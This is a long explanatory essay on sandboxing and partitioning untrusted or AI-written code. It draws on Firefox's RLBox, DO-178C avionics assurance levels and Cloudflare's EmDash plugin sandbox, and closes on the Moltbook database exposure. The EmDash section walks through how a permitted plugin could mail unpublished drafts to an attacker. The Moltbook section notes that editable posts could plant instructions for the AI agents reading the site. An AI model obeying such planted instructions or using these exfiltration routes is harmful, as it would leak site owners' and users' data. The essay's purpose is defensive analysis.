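Many systems for containing libraries don't require checks. In *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software*, Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues (2022) measured the consequences with ConfFuzz, a tool they built that treats one part of a running program as hostile, alters the data it passes to the rest, and watches for memory errors there. They applied it to 25 popular applications in 39 arrangements and found 629 distinct flaws. In 379 of these, a component that a sandbox was supposed to contain could harm the program using it, and 124 of the 379 involved improper writes to memory.

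One of the flaws was in ImageMagick, an image-processing program that uses the ghostscript library. An earlier research system had put the library in a separate process, but ghostscript could still call an ImageMagick function for delivering messages. Ghostscript supplied the text, its length and the address to copy it to, and ImageMagick didn't properly check any of them. An attacker who hijacked ghostscript could therefore repeatedly write any data into ImageMagick's memory.

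The developers of most of these programs never expected an attack from one of their own libraries. The 629 flaws therefore show what a team can expect if it adds a sandbox to existing software and changes nothing else. They don't measure how often RLBox's users write bad checks. The tool found no flaws in three of the sandboxing arrangements. The number of flaws in an interface was related to the complexity of its data, not to its number of functions, and a handful of complicated objects often accounted for most of the flaws. A team that wants to contain an AI-written component can therefore ask for an interface that returns plain numbers and short lists instead of elaborate linked structures.

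Lefeuvre and colleagues considered RLBox the most comprehensive defence available, but noted that it depends heavily on hand-written checks, with no guarantee that they are right. Its automatic checks are also partial. They can confirm that a piece of text ends where it should, but not that it is free of formatting commands that the browser might obey. *SoK* (2024), a survey of research on dividing software into compartments, calls it a "widespread misconception" that interface safety is a separate problem from containment. *Compartmentalization-Aware Automated Program Repair* (2026) explores using software to repair flaws in these interfaces automatically.

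Firefox has also had a faulty check. In May 2026, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* described a sample of the security bugs that Mozilla had found with AI models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. One bug allowed an escape from RLBox through a gap in the logic that verifies values as Firefox copies them out of the sandbox. Mozilla had qualified its 2021 claim with "assuming we did it right", and this bug was a case where that condition was not met.

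The code that confines a library's memory access can fail too. Mozilla's *Crash in nsExpatDriver::WillBuildModel* records that developers corrected pointer arithmetic in RLBox itself after a crash in the XML parser's sandbox. In 2024 they traced another crash to RLBox's support code for wasm2c, which could release memory at an address it had never set. Mozilla judged that attackers couldn't exploit this second bug, because Firefox's memory allocator would always leave a harmless value in the address's place.

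The 2026 sample also includes a flaw in the compiler that Firefox uses for WebAssembly from websites. The compiler could wrongly skip a step that sets up an object in memory, potentially letting an attacker read and write memory at will. The bug didn't affect RLBox's libraries, which don't pass through that compiler. But it remained after researchers inside and outside Mozilla had tested the compiler heavily, so a team shouldn't assume that a WebAssembly compiler is correct just because it is mature.

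### Answers that pass the check

Even a perfect version of the Graphite check would only show that a position lies within the text. If the right answer is 7 and Graphite returns 3, Firefox accepts the 3 and draws the text wrongly. This is tolerable for a font because garbled text does little harm, and because whoever made the font could already have drawn a 1 that looks like a 9, so taking over Graphite gains them little. Firefox also creates a new sandbox for each font, which stops one font from spoiling text in another. This nearly meets Bernstein's condition for untrusted code.

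Other components have more influence over what the browser does next. Narayan and colleagues saw little point in sandboxing the JavaScript engine this way, because an attacker who controls the engine already controls the page. They did sandbox zlib, which decompresses the scripts on web pages, even though a compromised copy could give Firefox a different, working script. To limit this risk, they used separate sandboxes for different websites and types of content, so that a malicious image can't reach the copy of a library that handles scripts.

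Separate sandboxes work against attacks that arrive in the data but not against a fault in the library's code, because every sandbox runs the same faulty code. Mozilla's claim about tampering needs the same qualification. A tampered Expat, like an address extractor written by an attacker, could misreport a document's contents without corrupting the browser's memory.

AI-written code often has this kind of fault. Suppose an AI writes a routine that calculates the sales tax on an order, and the shop's developers contain it with something like RLBox. Their check requires the answer to be a number between zero and the price of the order. If the routine uses last year's tax rate, the sandbox and the check both work as designed, but every answer passes and every customer pays the wrong amount.

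The caller can sometimes check the content of an answer as well as its form. If a component compresses files, the caller can decompress each result and compare it with the original. If it sorts a list, the caller can confirm that the items are in order and that none is missing. Checks like these can justify reading much less of the component, because they catch a wrong answer whatever caused it. A full check of the sales tax, though, would have to calculate the tax again, and the developers would then need a reason to trust the second calculation.

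Expat and Hunspell had been in wide use for years before Mozilla sandboxed them, so Firefox's developers could rely mostly on that experience as evidence that the libraries normally produce correct output. A component that an AI wrote last week has no such record, so a team has to get that evidence from tests or from reading the code. If an AI also writes the checks at the sandbox boundary, a person should read those checks most carefully.

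## How aircraft software earns lower assurance behind a partition

Mozilla's developers decided for themselves how much less to worry about a library once RLBox contained it, but civil aviation has written rules for this. The main one is DO-178C, a 2011 standard for aircraft software from the US body RTCA, which its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C. Under DO-178C, a component may need less assurance if a partition, an enforced separation between programs that share a computer, keeps it from disrupting more critical software.

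The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178C as one way to comply with its regulations. According to the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), manufacturers who choose the standard should satisfy every objective for their software's level. An objective is a result they have to demonstrate, such as tests that cover all the requirements.

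### Levels A to E

Safety engineers set the assurance level before the programmers start. They work out what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed, and the severity of that failure determines the minimum level for the function's software. The table's objective counts come from Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for aircraft software, and its descriptions of failures largely follow adacovex's *DO-178C DAL Levels*, the documentation for a compliance checker.

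| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: prevents safe flight or landing | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: large reduction in safety margins | 69 |
| C | Major: significant extra work for the crew | 62 |
| D | Minor: slight extra work for the crew | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

Some objectives also require independence, which Ansys' *What is DO-178C* defines as verification by someone who did not produce the item.

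Level A has only two more objectives than Level B. At Level A, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, and developers must verify any machine code the compiler added that has no counterpart in the source. The large drop is between Levels C and D. Level D has 36 fewer objectives, and many of those removed concern detailed design and source code. According to an FAA guide to the changes in DO-178C, Level D software no longer has to meet the objectives for developing detailed requirements and source code. Developers still write source code at Level D, but the standard's objectives for reviewing it apply only at Level C and above.

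DO-178C no longer requires any code review for a component that moves from Level A to Level D. Its developers must still write requirements for it and test the finished program against them, including with abnormal inputs. The standard requires nothing at Level E, which might include the software that plays in-flight films.

### From separate computers to a shared one

Aircraft designers used to separate programs by giving them separate hardware. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999), a study sponsored by the FAA and NASA, describes aircraft in which the autopilot, the flight management system and the displays each had their own computers. Faults rarely spread between them because they shared so little. But a large airliner could have as many as 50 processors for its major functions, and manufacturers wanted to save money, weight and power by running several functions on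 one machine.

On a shared machine without partitions, a fault in the least important program can bring down the most important one, so engineers have to build every program to the highest assurance level present. Rushby saw that this could make aircraft less safe because it discourages manufacturers from adding helpful features, such as continuous self-tests or advisory messages for the pilot, which would need Level A assurance if they ran beside Level A code. With partitions, developers can build each part to its own level and spend their effort on the parts that matter most.

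Rushby proposed a "Gold Standard" for partitions, which is that they should contain faults as effectively as an ideal system in which each program has its own processor and devices, and all messages between programs travel on dedicated lines. He also gave a version that is easier to test, in which software in one partition must not affect the behaviour or performance of software in another. Developers can then test a program on the real computer with the other partitions empty, and expect it to run the same way once they are full. The second version needs qualifying when programs exchange data, because one program's output is supposed to affect the program that uses it.

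### Memory, time and shared devices

Partitions usually protect memory with hardware that checks each access against a table of the locations the running program may use. Only the operating system's kernel can change the table. When the kernel switches from one program to another, it saves and restores the processor's working values so each program resumes where it stopped. Rushby blames the loss of the Phobos I spacecraft on a failure of memory separation, in which a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight-control function.

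He also considered software fault isolation, the technique that Firefox now uses for its libraries. Researchers had reported that its checks slowed programs by as little as 4%. But engineers must analyse every program they contain this way, whereas they can certify a hardware mechanism once. Radiation can also flip a bit in memory while a program is running, making an address unsafe even though it was safe when engineers analysed the program.

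Rushby estimated how much the risk from bit flips rises when programs share a processor. Let *p* be the chance that a bit flip hits any one program, and *x* the chance that the flip then makes that program corrupt another. If *n* similar programs share the processor, a flip somewhere is *n* times as likely, but the chance that it corrupts a particular other program falls by the same factor. The risk to each program therefore rises from *p* to *p*(1 + *x*), regardless of *n*. If *x* is 1%, the risk goes up by 1%. Rushby thought such an increase was unlikely to matter. He worried more about a flip in the memory-protection hardware, which could repeatedly send one program's data into another's memory.

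A program can also harm programs in other partitions by taking too much processor time. To prevent this, the kernel can give each partition a fixed slot, such as 20 milliseconds in every 100, and use a timer to take back control. But a program that overruns its slot may have locked a device that others need, or left it in an unusable state. Rushby concluded that a separate program should manage each such device, rather than partitions sharing it directly, so that one partition's mistakes can't affect the service that others get.

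Rushby attributes the loss of the Clementine spacecraft to a software fault that sent garbage over an unprotected connection to a device, which treated it as a command to fire all the thrusters without limit. Other devices write directly to memory, which on some computers bypasses the hardware checks, so a faulty program could use one to overwrite another partition's memory. One remedy he suggests is to cut or hard-wire some of the device's address lines so that it physically cannot reach the other partitions.

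### What the partition costs

If a partition is the only thing protecting a Level A program from a Level D one, a fault in the partition can be catastrophic. The partition must therefore meet the assurance level of the most critical software it protects. DDC-I's *Safety Critical Software Whitepaper Summary* (2026), from a company that sells operating systems for aircraft, applies the same rule to the operating system as a whole.

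This is a strong reason to keep the kernel simple. Rushby recommends managing shared devices in their own partitions instead of in the kernel, though engineers have to verify those partitions too. As a warning, he cites the Magellan spacecraft, where a kernel design fault left a program stuck in a loop that did nothing except reset the watchdog timer, a device for catching stuck programs. He calls such faults "unconscionable" in a safety-critical system.

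DO-178C also covers data that crosses the partition. When a program receives data from one at a lower assurance level, reviewers must confirm that the receiving program can protect itself from bad inputs. According to the FAA guide, DO-178C added this requirement and cleared up confusion over whether the previous edition had tolerated breaches of partitioning. Firefox protects itself in a similar way by checking the text positions it receives from the Graphite font library.

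A program that moves the aircraft's control surfaces stays at Level A even behind a perfect partition, because it still has authority over those surfaces. Partitioning can only remove the need for the extra assurance that a component would require because of what it might do to other components.

### A cabin display beside a flight-control program

Suppose one computer runs a 10,000-line flight-control program and a 20,000-line cabin-pressure display program. Flight control is at Level A. The aircraft has a separate low-pressure alarm, so the safety engineers class a blank or wrong display as a minor failure.

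Without a partition, the display software could overwrite the flight-control program's memory or use up its processor time. All 30,000 lines therefore need Level A assurance, including the routines that draw the numbers on the screen.

Now suppose the team adds 5,000 lines of partitioning code to the kernel. That code and the flight-control program need Level A assurance, but the display drops to Level D. The display then has to meet 26 objectives instead of 71, and nobody has to review its source code. The amount of Level A code falls from 30,000 lines to 15,000.

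How much work the partition saves depends on how much Level A code it adds and how much it avoids. If the display had only 2,000 lines, the team would add 5,000 lines of Level A code to avoid having to bring those 2,000 up to Level A. Reuse can change that calculation, because the FAA has a procedure for accepting an approved component's evidence again in later projects.

The partition doesn't make the display accurate. If the designers later remove the separate alarm and the crew have to rely on the display to notice a leak, a wrong reading becomes much more dangerous. The display then needs a higher assurance level, even though neither its code nor the partition has changed.

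The display in the example would still be Level D if an AI wrote it, because the level depends on the effect of a failure and not on the author. An AI that makes more mistakes than a person might cause more wrong readings, but each one is still minor as long as the alarm is there. The team must also write the requirements and run the tests needed for Level D. This is a much better argument for skipping code review than the sandbox alone, because somebody has worked out what a wrong display would do.

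### Cars and medical devices

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, calls the same idea "freedom from interference". Its ratings for safety requirements run from ASIL A to ASIL D, and here D is the strictest. If components with different ratings share a computer, developers must build all of them to the highest rating unless they can show that a failure in a lower-rated component can't cause a higher-rated one to violate its safety requirements. The standard covers interference through timing, memory and the exchange of data, a list close to Rushby's. As in aviation, the software that enforces the partitions must meet the highest rating of any component it separates.

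IEC 62304, the standard for medical-device software, refers to the separation of software parts as "segregation". Each part of a system inherits the class of the whole unless the manufacturer documents a reason for a different class and explains how the parts are separate. Class C, the strictest, covers software whose failure could lead to death or serious injury. For this software, the manufacturer must also identify any segregation needed to control risk and state how to ensure that it works. The standard's example is to run the parts on different processors, the arrangement that Rushby's partitions are meant to imitate. The standard gives far less detail on how to separate programs that share a processor.

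### What regulators have said about AI

Recent writing on AI by aviation regulators is mostly about models that operate in an aircraft or assist its crew. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that the proposed rules cover systems trained by supervised and unsupervised machine learning, and that EASA will extend them to generative AI later. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a new draft of its technical guidance for comment, adding reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency was moving toward specific requirements for each area of aviation.

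EASA (2026) comes closer to the question of AI-written code in a paper it presented to a conference of aviation authorities in September. The paper covers AI tools in general and does not name coding assistants. According to EASA, a tool may need no qualification (formal evidence that it is fit for its purpose) if people fully and independently verify its output. An organisation that relies on the output in safety-related work without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. EASA also states that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations".

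Qualifying a coding model would be difficult. EASA notes that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of systems that learn from data. A manufacturer will therefore usually find it easier to verify the code through review and testing than to qualify the model that wrote it.

EASA doesn't explain whether the lighter checks at Level D would count as full verification. A similar rule in DO-178C requires an ordinary tool to be qualified when it replaces or reduces a required step and nobody verifies its output as the standard demands. By that rule, the Level D tests would probably be enough for an AI-written Level D component. The paper doesn't mention partitions, so a partition could reduce the checking of AI-written code only by lowering the component's level.

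DO-178C also has a rule, written for conventional code generators, that would suit AI models. The FAA guide explains that changing the generator or its settings may change the resulting code, so developers should analyse the effect. A team that switches to a newer AI model halfway through a project has the same problem.

More specific standards are being developed. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), workshop slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, lists a draft of ISO 22440 with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. It also lists ED-324, an aviation standard on AI due at the end of 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) names ED-324 as a highlight among almost 150 standards in development. *BWB and AI* (2026), by the aviation consultancy JDA Solutions, found no FAA rule or circular for assessing an aircraft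 designed with AI. The consultancy expects the FAA to hold AI-generated designs to the existing safety requirements. Applying the same approach to code would leave DO-178C's levels unchanged.

### What cloud sandboxes lack

Rushby compared two ways to build partitions. A full operating system can separate the programs, as it does for containers in the cloud, but the separation then depends on a great deal of code. A minimal kernel can instead separate them while each partition has its own operating-system services, which is closer to how small virtual machines work. Cloud hosts commonly use Linux for either arrangement, but Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, and no one has produced Level A evidence for it.

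Aviation engineers also need evidence that the particular partition they use works. Rapita Systems quotes a warning in ARINC 653, a standard for partitioned aircraft operating systems, that nobody should take compliance with the standard as assurance of "robust partitioning". DiVito (1998), working for NASA, wrote a formal definition of partitioning in the language of a proof-checking system and applied it to three candidate designs. A cloud customer who learns only that some code "runs in a container" knows the mechanism but has no comparable evidence that it works.

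Cloud sandboxes also control timing and communication less strictly than aircraft partitions do. They commonly cap a program's processor use without guaranteeing when it will run, a guarantee that flight control needs but most websites don't. Rushby wanted one partition to send data to another only if the system's specification authorised that connection, whereas many cloud sandboxes let the code inside contact any address on the internet.

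Aviation authorities judge software as part of a particular aircraft, and Rushby (2001), in *Modular Certification*, wrote that there was no established basis for certifying components independently of that use. A cloud provider usually doesn't know what its customers' code is for, since it sells the same sandbox to someone testing a game and someone running a payroll. Only the customer can work out what a failure would do, and without that assessment the code has no assurance level that the sandbox could justify lowering.

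In one respect, a cloud sandbox has to do more than an aircraft partition, because it must also keep data secret. Aircraft partitions mainly protect programs from each other's accidental faults, so Rushby was willing to let the kernel leave old values in some processor registers when it switched programs, as long as the next program didn't depend on them. In computer security this is unacceptable, because the next program could read the previous program's data. A cloud sandbox may run a stranger's code on a machine that also holds other customers' secrets, and that code may be written to search for leftover values.

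## EmDash and plugins that run without anyone reading them

Cloudflare, which runs websites and programs for other businesses on its network, has made the most explicit recent case for running code the user hasn't read. On 1 April 2026 it released a test version of EmDash, a content management system (CMS), or software for writing and publishing a website's pages. Taylor and Kane wrote in *Introducing EmDash* that a site could run and trust a plugin "without the EmDash site ever seeing the code".

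They contrast this with WordPress, the CMS behind more than 40% of websites. A WordPress plugin runs inside WordPress, with direct access to the site's database and files. Taylor and Kane attribute 96% of WordPress sites' security issues to plugins. People at WordPress.org review each plugin before listing it. In April the queue held more than 800 plugins and took at least two weeks to clear. Taylor and Kane argue that a site needs such vetting far less when a sandbox limits what a plugin can do. Even if a plugin had tens of thousands of lines of code, the person installing it would know "exactly what access they are granting to it".

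The WordPress review is also weaker than the length of its queue suggests. WotWP's *How EmDash moderates its plugin registry* (2026), a vendor's blog post, points out that WordPress.org's volunteers review a plugin when its developer first submits it. Later updates go live on upload, and the directory's published guidance mentions no review of them, whereas a sandbox applies to every version.

### What the sandbox enforces

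Each sandboxed plugin runs in its own V8 isolate, a separate instance of Chrome's JavaScript engine with its own memory. An isolate starts in under five milliseconds, according to *Cloudflare just launched EmDash, and its plugin sandbox is the real story*, so it is practical for a site to run one for every plugin.

A plugin's developer lists the permissions it needs, which EmDash calls capabilities, in a manifest file. For example, `content:read` lets a plugin read the site's content, and `network:request` lets it contact the web hosts listed in the manifest. A plugin that declares no capabilities can use only its own storage. EmDash shows the list to the site's administrator before installation and prompts them again if an update adds a permission.

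The plugin can't open the site's database. It has to send each request to a "bridge", a part of the main EmDash program that checks the plugin's permissions before carrying out the request. If a plugin with only `content:read` tries to create an article, the bridge refuses. The isolate blocks ordinary network calls, so web requests also go through the bridge, which checks the host against the manifest's list. EmDash's *Plugin Sandbox* lists the default limits for each plugin run on Cloudflare: 50 milliseconds of processor time, 30 seconds overall, ten outgoing requests and about 128 megabytes of memory.

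This is a large improvement on WordPress, where a contact-form plugin can read unpublished posts and send them anywhere. Taylor and Kane describe a "strict guarantee" that a plugin can perform only the actions in its manifest. But the manifest lists broad actions, such as sending email, and leaves the details to the plugin's code.

### Mailing a draft to a stranger

Taylor and Kane's sample plugin emails a site's editors when someone publishes a post. It declares two permissions, `read:content` (since renamed `content:read`) and `email:send`. EmDash runs the plugin each time someone saves an item. The plugin then checks whether the item is a published post and, if so, sends the title to editors@example.com.

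The check and the address are both in the plugin's code, and neither is in the manifest. A hostile author could therefore change them and leave the manifest alone:

1. An editor saves a draft about a merger that the company hasn't announced.
2. EmDash runs the plugin, because someone has saved an item.
3. The plugin skips the check for published posts and reads the draft.
4. It asks the bridge to email the text to the attacker.
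5. The bridge confirms that the plugin has `email:send`, and the message goes out.

The plugin stays in its isolate and uses only permissions that the administrator approved. Taylor and Kane wrote that the sample has "no external network access", which is true of web requests, but the plugin can still send a draft off the site by email. Like Netscape's DNS helper, it has lost much of its access but can still do harm. The resource limits do little to prevent this, since one message can hold a whole article and the limits reset at the next save.

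The attack works only if a plugin can see drafts and email anyone. The sample plugin checks whether a post is published, which would be pointless if EmDash never showed it drafts. EmDash's *Capabilities and security* (May 2026) sets one further condition on `email:send`, that the site has another plugin set up to deliver mail. That delivery plugin could limit recipients, but the documentation doesn't mention any such limit. EmDash's *The plugin manifest*, from the same month, lists a field for permitted web hosts but none for permitted recipients.

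An honest mistake could have the same result. EmDash comes with guidance for AI agents on building plugins, so AI models will probably write many of them. Suppose a site owner asks an AI for a plugin that tells subscribers about new posts, and the AI leaves out the check that a post has been published. The plugin then sends every subscriber the merger draft the first time an editor saves it.

The administrator can't catch any of this on the approval screen, because the honest, faulty and hostile versions all request the same two permissions. An update that changes only the recipient requests no new permissions, so EmDash has no reason to seek approval again. Zorz (2026) adds in *Cloudflare's EmDash 1.0 makes sandboxed plugins ask for access first* that EmDash enforces whatever the administrator approved, "including approvals granted without a glance".

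EmDash's developers acknowledge the gap. *Capabilities and security* lists behaviour within a granted capability among the things that the sandbox can't enforce, and adds that "audit-time review is the only check" on it. The example there is `content:write`, which lets a plugin edit any of the site's content and not only what the plugin created. Other permissions and combinations carry similar risks:

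| Permissions | What a hostile plugin could do without escaping |
|---|---|
| `content:read` alone | Read content, with few ways to send it out |
| `content:read` and `email:send` | Mail drafts to anyone |
| `users:read` and `email:send` | Send fake login requests to the site's users |
| `content:read` and `network:request` | Send drafts to any account on a permitted host |
| `content:write` | Rewrite or delete any article |

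A compromised plugin that can read drafts and has `network:request` can leak them, even though the manifest limits which hosts it may contact. *Cloudflare just launched EmDash* gives the example of a plugin that may contact only hooks.slack.com, the address that receives automated messages for the chat service Slack, and concludes that a compromised plugin can't send data to an attacker's server. But every Slack customer receives messages at that same host, and the bridge checks only the host, so an attacker with a Slack account could have the plugin post the drafts to that account.

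### Limiting the recipients

EmDash could close the email gap the same way it limits web requests. The manifest would have a new field for permitted recipients, perhaps called `allowedRecipients`. The sample's manifest would list editors@example.com, the approval screen would show that address, and the bridge would block email to any other.

A plugin's author usually doesn't know the editors' addresses, so the administrator would have to enter them during installation. Some plugins can't work with a fixed list, such as a contact form that has to reply to whoever fills it in. EmDash would need a separate, unrestricted permission for such plugins, as it already has for web requests to arbitrary hosts, and somebody would still have to review the plugins that use it.

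Another option is a permission to read only published content. The bridge would withhold drafts, and EmDash would also have to stop running the plugin when someone saves a draft, because the save notice includes the item's title. Either option would keep drafts from reaching a stranger. Even with both, a hostile plugin could send the editors a convincing fake login link. To prevent that, the bridge could write the message from a fixed template and let the plugin decide only when to send it. The plugin would then come close to Bernstein's definition of untrusted code, but it could do little more than a setting could.

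Site owners can act without waiting for a new manifest. Taylor and Kane suggest that a hosting company could set rules for which plugins people may install, based on the permissions each plugin requests. One such rule would require review for any plugin that can both read drafts and send data out, and be less strict with a plugin that can only read. A reviewer could concentrate on what data reaches the function that sends mail. This would work well when the author is honest, but an author who wants to hide something can make that path very hard to follow through tens of thousands of lines of code.

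### What useful plugins need

WordPress co-founder Matt Mullenweg replied to the launch on his blog, ma.tt. He called WordPress plugins' ability to change every part of a site "a feature, not a bug", and wrote that EmDash's sandboxing breaks down once you look at what most of those plugins do.

EmDash's documentation partly supports him. In April, a sandboxed plugin couldn't add its own web endpoints to a site, supply new kinds of content block, or bring its own admin pages built with React, a common tool for web interfaces. Tessl's *Creating EmDash plugins*, a copy of the project's guide for AI agents, lists several kinds of feature that still need the "native" format, including anything that needs access to the main program or components for drawing the site's pages. A native plugin runs inside the site with full access, much as a WordPress plugin does. The registry, EmDash's public plugin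 catalogue, doesn't accept native plugins, so a developer has to add them to the site's code.

In *We Shipped Our First EmDash Plugin*, Dubey (2026) describes how his team moved Listora, a plugin for building directories, from WordPress to EmDash and published it in October. The sandboxed part works and takes up about 13 kilobytes, but a site owner still can't get a finished directory with one click. Dubey attributes this to EmDash's design rather than a missing feature.

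So the sandbox can work as intended and still leave the most powerful plugins outside it, where review is the main safeguard. Zorz's examples show that many plugins with narrower jobs can run inside it. A search plugin needs access to published articles and one outside service, and an image optimiser needs access to the media library. It is hard to judge so far how much of WordPress's range such plugins could cover, because the EmDash registry held 37 plugins when its developers tested their screening system in the autumn, and Mullenweg puts the number for WordPress at 62,000.

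Mullenweg instead thinks AI will let WordPress fix the flaws in its plugins within about 18 months. That would mean finding and repairing bad code on a very large scale, while leaving plugins with the access they have now.

### Sites outside Cloudflare

Mullenweg's other objection was that the plugin security "only works on Cloudflare", and in April he was right. Anyone could run EmDash on their own server with Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript, but plugins there ran inside the main program with full access. EmDash's *Plugin Sandbox* called the manifest in that setting "documentation, not enforcement" and advised owners to review any plugin's source code before installing it. Cloudflare customers could supposedly trust the same code without reading it.

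By May this had changed. *Capabilities and security* refers to sandbox runners, the components that start and confine plugins, for both Node.js and Cloudflare, so a self-hosted site can apparently have a sandbox if its operator installs one. The strength of that sandbox is unclear because, according to the page, resource limits vary between runners, and it gives figures only for Cloudflare's.

Without a runner, EmDash doesn't run plugins that are set up as sandboxed. In April, trying to load one produced an error, and by May EmDash skipped them at startup instead. With a small edit to a settings file, the operator can still move a plugin to the list that runs with full access, where none of the limits in its manifest apply. EmDash warns operators to trust such a plugin as they would a native one.

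Plugins from the registry always need a runner, which on Cloudflare requires a paid plan. WotWP reports that sites on the free plan can browse the registry but can't install from it. Blocking these installs is much safer than allowing them without the sandbox, but it supports the commercial complaint that EmDash's features tie its users to Cloudflare, which Montti (2026) was still making in September in *EmDash 1.0 Challenges WordPress Freedom With Cloudflare Lock-In*.

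### From scanning code to screening listings

EmDash has always used other safeguards alongside the sandbox. The April 2026 version of EmDash's *Publishing Plugins* describes an automated security audit of every plugin version uploaded to its marketplace. The audit scans the code for signs of data theft, attempts to collect passwords, deliberately obscure code, cryptocurrency mining and suspicious network activity. The plugin's page shows the verdict, which is pass, warn or fail.

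This is technically consistent with Taylor and Kane's statement that the *site* need never see the code, but it means that in the month of the launch, EmDash's developers were already planning for a program to read plugins on the site's behalf. The audit covered each new version, which is more than WordPress.org appears to do. It is uncertain whether the audit would have caught the draft-mailing plugin, because a plugin that emails the text of articles may be stealing them or sending a newsletter.

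EmDash then replaced the marketplace. The June version of EmDash's *The plugin registry* describes a "decentralized successor" that no single company controls. Developers keep signed releases in their own accounts on AT Protocol, the network behind the social media service Bluesky. Independent services called labellers can mark a plugin as verified or call for its removal, and each site chooses which labellers to accept. The registry frees plugin authors from central marketplaces, as Taylor and Kane had wanted, but it also removes the one checkpoint every plugin had to pass.

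The registry launched with version 1.0 on 28 September, and the subtitle of Cloudflare's announcement, *EmDash 1.0* (2026), promised "a secure plugin registry". Before installing a plugin, EmDash checks that the publisher signed the release, that nobody has altered the file, and that the permissions match what the administrator approved. These checks show where the code came from but not what it does, and as Zorz notes, someone who hijacked a publisher's account could sign a malicious release correctly. EmDash can hide a bad plugin's listing in its own catalogue, but the release stays published.

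A form of review returned in October. *How EmDash uses Clef to moderate the plugin registry* (Buscemi, 2026) explains that Clef, an AI model from Cloudflare, now screens every listing before it appears in the catalogue. Clef answers nine questions about the listing's text and links, and eight about each icon and screenshot. The questions cover phishing, impersonation, scams, offensive content and attempts to manipulate the screening. If Clef puts the probability of any problem at 0.45 or higher, a person decides whether to show the listing.

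Buscemi justifies the screening as a way to keep publishing open to anyone without opening the catalogue to abuse. The screening also helps keep listings accurate, which the sandbox depends on. Administrators who approve a plugin's permissions rely on its listing to learn who made it and what it is for, and a false listing can lead them to approve permissions they would otherwise refuse.

Clef made the expected decision in all 63 runs of the public text tests (21 sample listings, tried three times each). It also passed all 37 plugin profiles in the registry at the time. These results concern only the listings. Buscemi describes no check of the plugins' code, and the June documentation doesn't mention one. The move to the registry therefore seems to have dropped the code audit, although EmDash's developers had called such review the only check on how a plugin uses its permissions.

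Part of the burden has gone back to the site owner. WotWP quotes newer registry documentation that tells owners to install code only from publishers they trust, and warns that a plugin with permission to change redirects can change where visitors end up. That advice relies on reputation, which Taylor and Kane had hoped the sandbox would make less important. Owners can also set EmDash to ignore releases younger than, say, 48 hours. The delay gives labellers time to flag a compromised release, but it helps only if somebody examines it in that time.

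### A boundary that AI agents wrote

AI agents did much of the work on EmDash. Taylor and Kane wrote that "our agents" had spent two months rebuilding WordPress from the ground up. AT Protocol's *The Code is the Easy Part* (2026), an interview with Kane, EmDash's lead engineer, credits the project to newly capable coding agents and an "unlimited token budget", which let him use the AI models as much as he liked. Kane had worked on EmDash full time since mid-January, and on launch day he told readers of the forum Hacker News that it wasn't "a vibe-coded weekend project". Mullenweg accepted that, but thought it had "some of that smell" and wrote that things broke at the edges.

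The agents wrote at most part of the boundary. V8 is Google's engine, and Cloudflare was running customers' code in V8 isolates long before EmDash existed. EmDash added the bridge and the code that reads manifests and shows permissions to administrators. Neither Kane nor Cloudflare has said which parts of that code AI wrote or how closely people read it. Judging by their general account of the project, AI probably wrote much of it.

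The bridge needs more scrutiny than any plugin because it can use the site's whole database, and a small mistake there could undo a limit for every plugin. For example, if a manifest permits all subdomains of a host with `*.example.com`, the bridge should accept `api.example.com`. If the code checked only that the name ends in `example.com`, without the dot in front, it would also accept `badexample.com`, which anyone could register. Plugins that contact only permitted hosts would still work, so ordinary use would not reveal the fault. Nothing suggests that EmDash has this bug, but Saltzer and Schroeder called for line-by-line inspection of protection software to catch errors of this kind.

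When Cloudflare moved its own blog to EmDash, its staff found that the software held up well overall, but scheduled posts didn't work until version 0.19.0. Sandboxing the plugins doesn't protect against a defect like that in the main program.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a security flaw in EmDash's plugin boundary, or a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities) for any part of EmDash. This is weak evidence that the boundary is sound, because EmDash had been stable for only about ten weeks and had few plugins in its registry, so attackers had little to gain from it. Chromium's developers review the messages that cross their sandbox far more heavily, and they still missed a flaw for 13 years.

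## Moltbook and harm that needs no escape

EmDash's developers decided how plugins reach a site's database, so a plugin's author can only request permissions. But when an AI builds a whole website, it often also writes the rules on who may read the data. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, went online in early 2026 without such rules.

AI agents posted, commented and voted on Moltbook, and each agent had a human owner. The site's founder wrote on X that he "didn't write a single line of code" for it. On 31 January, researchers from the security company Wiz browsed the site as ordinary visitors would. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that within minutes they could read and change everything in the site's database. They found about 1.5 million tokens, which work as the agents' passwords, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. Anyone with a token could post as that agent.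 Some private messages contained keys to OpenAI accounts, so the leak also put an unrelated service at risk.

Moltbook kept its data in Supabase, a service that hosts databases and lets web pages query them directly. A visitor's browser downloads the site's code, which includes the database's address and a key. Supabase intends this key to be public and relies on row-level security to protect the data. Row-level security is a set of rules that determine which rows of a table each user may read or change. For example, a rule could let people read a message only if they had sent or received it.

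Moltbook lacked these rules. The researchers copied the key and requested the names and tokens of three agents. The database sent them the tokens. With row-level security on, it would have returned an empty list or an error. Fortune (2026) reported that anyone on the internet could get this access without logging in.

The repair took several rounds. Moltbook's team closed the first tables in under two hours, but the researchers could still edit other people's posts and changed one to prove it. An attacker could have used this to plant instructions for the thousands of agents that read the site. After the team blocked editing, the researchers found another open table containing the addresses of 29,631 people who had signed up for a future product. The team closed the last gap a little over three hours after the first contact.

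### No boundary crossed

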